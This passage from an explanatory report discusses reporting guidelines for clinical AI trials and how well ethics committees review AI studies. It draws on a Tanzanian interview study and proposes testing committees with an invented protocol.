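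### Reporting standards

Several checklists specify what researchers should report. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocols of randomised trials of AI, and CONSORT-AI covers the reports of finished ones. Both date from 2020 and extend general guidelines for trials. Their items include the model version, how the team handles poor or missing inputs, and how outputs contribute to decisions. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers the small early studies that come before a large trial, in which clinicians use a model on real patients. The general SPIRIT and CONSORT guidelines have had new editions since 2025, but the AI extensions were written for the older ones, so trial teams need to consult the new editions alongside the extensions. Kwong and colleagues noted in 2022 that silent testing had received little discussion compared with model development and clinical trials.

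These checklists make a study easier to judge, but a team could follow all of them and still withhold a useful treatment. The most useful item for the radiotherapy study is in TRIPOD+AI, the guideline for prediction models. Researchers who follow it should report, where relevant, which treatments the patients in their data received and how they accounted for those treatments in the analysis. A committee that requested this information before approving the study would have learned that every past patient had radiotherapy.

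### How well ethics committees review AI studies

There is little direct evidence on how ethics committees review and supervise studies that feed AI outputs into care. Haule, Mloka and Aboud (2026), in *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, interviewed 25 members and staff of ten ethics committees in Tanzania in 2023 and 2024. Interviewees described heavy workloads, procedures that did not specifically cover AI, and a reliance on outside experts. The head of one committee's office said that monitoring AI research after approval was "nearly impossible with current resources". Only one of the 15 committee members interviewed was an information technologist. The interviews show where committees feel unprepared, but not how often they approve a harmful study or reject a good one. Committees in richer countries may have different problems.

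Ethics committees can lack expertise in ethics as well as in technical subjects. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* found many studies in which committee members lacked ethics expertise, and some people in those studies called for more training.

One remedy is to add an AI specialist to the committee, and Harvard Catalyst's *Educational Resources* include a guide to recruiting one. According to Huang, Emory uses a form to identify studies that involve advanced AI, and an expert reviewer usually advises the committee if the AI could influence treatment. Such advice should help with questions about privacy, updates and missing data. But an AI specialist might not think to ask how patients fare without radiotherapy. A trial statistician or an experienced oncologist could ask that without understanding neural networks.

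Researchers could test committees by sending many of them the same invented protocol, in which every past patient had received the treatment that the model would be used to withhold. They could then count how many committees noticed the problem and check whether having an AI specialist or a statistician made a difference.
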